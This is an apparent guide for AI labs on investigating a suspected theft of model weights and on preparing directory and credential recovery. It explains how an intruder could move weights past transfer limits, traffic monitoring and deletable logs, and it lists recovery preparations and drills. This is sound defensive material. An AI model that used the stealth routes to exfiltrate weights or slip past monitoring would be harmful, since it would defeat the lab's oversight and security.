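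A transfer limit is weaker evidence that no weights were stolen when the intruder had 60 days. At 100 megabits a second, an intruder could copy about 65 terabytes in that time, enough for 16 complete checkpoints. Traffic measurements can also miss a theft, because the intruder could hide weights in traffic that the lab considers normal, or copy them to another account inside the same cloud without using the lab's own connection. Investigators should therefore ask the cloud provider for its records of copies, shared backups and changes to storage permissions.

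A log review that finds no malicious activity is strong evidence only if the intruder could not have altered the logs, for example because they were sent over a one-way link to a separate system. If the intruder could have deleted entries, the review is weak evidence, and any gap in the logs should make the lab less confident that nothing happened.

An intruder packaged 76 code repositories on a Cloudflare server, and investigators couldn't confirm whether the intruder had taken them. Cloudflare assumed so and searched the repositories for secrets and flaws that an attacker could use. A lab should make the same assumption about its model weights if the intruder could read them and the transfer records are incomplete. Although it can't undo a theft, it can warn the government and prepare for someone to run the model without safeguards.

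### What to prepare and rehearse

A recovery plan stored in the company's document library may be unavailable when the lab needs it, or the intruder may have read it. Semperis' *What to Watch for When Using the Microsoft Active Directory Forest Recovery* suggests keeping passwords, documentation and tools somewhere that doesn't depend on the directory, such as on paper in a locked safe. A lab should also prepare:

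- clean laptops, phones and hardware keys for the response team;
- a printed list of people who may rebuild the identity system, with photographs and the names of colleagues who can vouch for them;
- offline backups of each directory from several dates;
- a list of every credential, with its owner and the systems that accept it, including credentials that staff think nobody uses;
- written authority for named people to disconnect the network or stop a model without waiting for a meeting.

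The last item matters because the decision is expensive and the people who normally make it may be unreachable through trusted channels. CISA's executive briefing *SolarWinds and AD/M365 Compromise* tells leaders to expect several days offline and to consider hiring outside specialists if their own staff lack experience. The lab should choose those specialists in advance.

At least once a year, the team should restore its directory on an isolated network, using only the contents of the safe, and time the work against Powell's 24-hour target. It should also practice the double krbtgt reset and an emergency change of signing keys. A smaller exercise is to pick 20 credentials at random and ask their owners to replace them that day. The team should deal with any credential that has no owner or that staff are afraid to replace.
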